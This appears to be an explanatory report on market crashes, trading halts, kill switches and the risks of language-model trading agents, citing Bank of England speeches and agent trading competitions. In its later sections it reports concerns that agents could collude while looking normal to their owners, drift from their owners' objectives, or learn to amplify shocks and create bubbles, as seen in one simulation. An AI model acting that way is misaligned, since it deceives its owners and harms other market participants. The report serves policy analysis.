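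On 10 and 11 October 2025, about a week before Alpha Arena began, leverage caused most of the damage when crypto prices fell. President Trump announced new tariffs on China, and bitcoin fell by about 14%, from around $122,000 to around $105,000. This wiped out the collateral of anyone who had bought with more than about 7 times leverage. Many smaller coins fell much further. The data company CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of leveraged positions liquidated by exchanges within a day, most of them bets on rising prices.

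Some traders who had bet correctly on falling prices also lost their positions. When an exchange such as Hyperliquid cannot sell a liquidated position at an acceptable price, it can close profitable positions on the other side to balance its books. A trader who held a short position in one coin to offset a long position in another could lose the short and be left with the long while prices fell.

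| Episode | Main amplifier | Role of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Funds with similar positions, using leverage | Possible, in estimates of risk |
| May 2010 | Automatic selling in a thin market | No clear sign |
| October 2025 | Leverage and forced sales | Likely for some traders, but nobody measured it |

Some of the traders with high leverage in 2025 may also have gambled knowingly.

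### No documented crash from language-model agents

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of language-model agents disrupting a wider financial market. The rushes on DX Terminal Pro affected only that market.

Officials' warnings describe what might happen. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, covers trading agents because their use could plausibly lead to harm. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents show how hard it is to control agents and groups of agents. For actual market moves that year, it points to more familiar causes, such as hedge funds reducing their leverage in French government bonds.

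One reason may be that few professional firms let agents act freely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports results from an October survey of UK financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority.

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
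| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover all financial uses, so the share of firms with autonomous trading agents is probably smaller. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, also believes that firms make limited use of agents in systemically important functions.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that AI agents have never contributed to a market disruption. Exchanges do not publish which orders come from language models, and investigators took almost five months to explain the 2010 flash crash even though they had complete trading records.

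Current agents are also too slow to repeat the fast trading of 2010. Those in Alpha Arena and on DX Terminal Pro made a decision only every two to five minutes. The E-mini's steepest fall, from 2:41 to the pause, took four and a half minutes, so many of these agents would have made only one decision in that time. But their automatic stop orders and liquidations would still have gone through at full speed.

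### How the safeguards work

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US stocks when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day. In 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, so the flash crash did not trigger it. The S&P 500 fell by up to 8.6% that day, which is enough to reach today's 7% threshold. But the index was already down more than 4% before the crash began, so a halt at 7% would have come after most of the crash had happened.

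Halts for single stocks use narrower limits. During most of the day, most large US stocks cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. This rule would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. The five-second pause in the E-mini came from a different safeguard, software that checks whether the next trades, including any stop orders they trigger, would move the price too far.

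Pre-trade risk checks apply to individual orders before they reach the market. Since 2011, the SEC has required brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or appear to be mistakes because of their price or size. Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had inadequate checks on 1 August 2012, when its faulty software sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it for breaking the risk-check rule.

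A kill switch cancels an algorithm's waiting orders and stops it from placing new ones. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop the faulty software, so a kill switch could have prevented most of the loss if someone had used it quickly. The switch does not close existing positions, so a leveraged position stays open with nothing to manage it and can still be liquidated.

### Do halts calm markets?

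The best evidence that halts work comes from the E-mini, where the price stopped falling during the five-second pause. This is only one case, and the price might have recovered anyway, since it had fallen far enough to attract buyers. But it began to recover within seconds of the pause, while the selling program was still running.

In March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days.

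| Date | Change at the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | −7.6% |
| 12 March | −9.5% |
| 16 March | −12.0% |
| 18 March | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold, and a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. The exchanges had some interest in this conclusion because they designed the system. On three of the four days, prices ended lower than they had been at the halt. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because a halt can give buyers time to return but can't make them pay more than they think a stock is worth, and bad news had lowered the stocks' value.

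Halts can also speed up the selling they are supposed to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a trader must sell shares by the end of the day to raise cash. The price is $94, and in an hour it is equally likely to be $93 or $95, so the trader has no reason to hurry. Now suppose that trading stops for the day if the price reaches $93, and that missing the deadline costs the trader $1 a share. Waiting then costs 50 cents a share on average, so the trader sells immediately. If many traders do the same, their sales push the price to $93 and cause the halt.

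In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in its main index of large stocks, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the first day under the new rules, the fall reached 7% within minutes of the market reopening from the first halt. The index fell 7% again three days later, and the market closed after less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rules. The gap between the two thresholds was unusually small, which gave traders a strong reason to sell as soon as the market reopened. Frightened investors might also have sold without the rules, so the speed of the fall suggests a magnet effect but doesn't prove it.

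*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In their model, the prospect of a halt lowers prices and raises volatility, which makes the halt more likely. The working group that studied March 2020 found no significant magnet effect, perhaps because the US thresholds are much further apart than China's were. Three of the halts that month also came within minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to anticipate them.

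Halts in single stocks can also make a fund's price diverge from the value of the stocks it holds. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks. Normally, arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When they couldn't trade either the fund or its stocks, or didn't know what one of them was worth, some funds fell much further than the stocks they held.

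Language-model agents may react to halts differently from people. A five-second pause could begin and end between two of an agent's decisions. A fifteen-minute halt would give it time to read the news and reconsider, but if thousands of agents share a model and read the same news, they may all decide to sell when trading resumes. Agents could also learn about the magnet effect from their training data and try to sell before the halt, and an overconfident agent would overestimate its chance of selling in time.

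### The Bank of England's ideas

The Bank of England has discussed trading agents in more detail than most central banks. In a letter to members of parliament, reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), it rejected criticism that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It was already planning simulations of herding by agents.

The fullest statement came on 30 June in *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability at a central banking conference in Portugal (Breeden, 2026). Breeden reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warns that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in the same way to the same prompts or triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis. The danger is greater if their objectives drift away from what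 their owners or the public want.

Breeden suggests three subjects for research with the BIS and the Bundesbank:

- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough
- whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals
- whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown".

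These questions are not yet proposals for rules. The second would be hard to put into practice, because an agent that holds back from selling in a crisis may lose money for its owner. Owners would therefore have a reason to remove that instruction, just as they would with the stabilising prompts that Ouyang and Sui proposed.

A market-wide kill switch for agents could also backfire. Suppose sellers want to sell 100 units, 30 of them through agents, and buyers want to buy 80, 32 of them through agents. Supply exceeds demand by 20 units. Switching off all the agents leaves 70 units for sale and demand for 48, so the gap grows to 22 units in a smaller market. Switching off only the faulty agents would be better, but someone would have to identify them within minutes.

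Breeden also considers it unrealistic to have a person check every action an agent takes. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, said in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch, and that a firm's managers are responsible for any harm. These positions are compatible, since a person can watch an agent's total losses without approving each order.

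Hall has been more concerned with what agents might learn than with simple faults. Milliken (2024), in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*, quotes a warning from the same speech that neural networks could learn the value of "actively amplifying an external shock". Dou, Goldstein and Ji's planning programs later learned something similar in simulation, creating bubbles and selling to trend-followers. However, Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reports that Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets.

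Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", a speech at a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Kill switches would do little about collusion, because colluding agents may make steady profits and appear to their owners to be working properly. The threat to liquidity is close to what happened in 2010, when automated systems withdrew from the market. A kill switch that turned off agents acting as market makers would also remove liquidity.

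### Which harms the safeguards could reduce

Halts mainly protect against unstable prices. They do little for an agent that steadily loses money to better-informed traders or spends too much on fees, because both can happen when prices are stable. Pre-trade checks could help with all three harms, but only if brokers use them to limit how much agents trade and borrow, as well as to catch mistakes.

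| Safeguard | Losses to better-informed traders | Trading costs | Unstable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Little effect | Little effect | Gives buyers time to return, but may speed up selling beforehand |
| Single-stock halt | Prevents trades at extreme prices | Little effect | Limits sudden jumps, but can disrupt related funds |
| Limits on position size and leverage | Smaller losses on each trade | Lower fees on each trade | Fewer forced sales |
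| Limit on turnover | Fewer losing trades | Large reduction | Slower rushes to buy, but also slower corrections |
| A firm's kill switch | Stops further losses once someone uses it | Stops further costs once someone uses it | Stops one faulty agent |
| Market-wide kill switch for agents | Brief effect | Brief effect | Could stop a shared error, but also removes buyers |

The ordinary error checks would have caught Kimi's accidental bet of 98% of its money in KellyBench. They would probably have missed Qwen's 1,418 trades in Alpha Arena's second round, because each order could look normal on its own. A limit on turnover would have stopped most of those trades. If buying and selling a stock costs 0.1% in total, an agent that replaces its whole portfolio every trading day loses about 22% a year to costs, while one that can replace it only once a month loses about 1.2%. The limit would work whether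 the agent trades too much because it is overconfident or because its owner told it to.

A turnover limit would need an exception for sales that reduce risk, or it could trap an agent in a falling position. With that exception, the limit would not prevent a rush to sell, so platforms would still have to spread out large sales or vary their risk rules, as in Kohli's simulations. Limits on leverage would reduce such rushes by reducing forced sales. Bitcoin's 14% fall in October 2025 would not have forced anyone trading at a leverage of 2 to sell.

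US stock-market halts also do not apply to cryptocurrency, where many of the agents with real money have traded so far. Crypto exchanges operate around the clock and have no common circuit breaker. If one exchange stopped trading in a crisis, traders could continue on the others, but those who also held positions on the halted exchange might be unable to add collateral or close losing positions there. For agents trading crypto, limits that each platform sets in advance are likely to be more useful than a halt.
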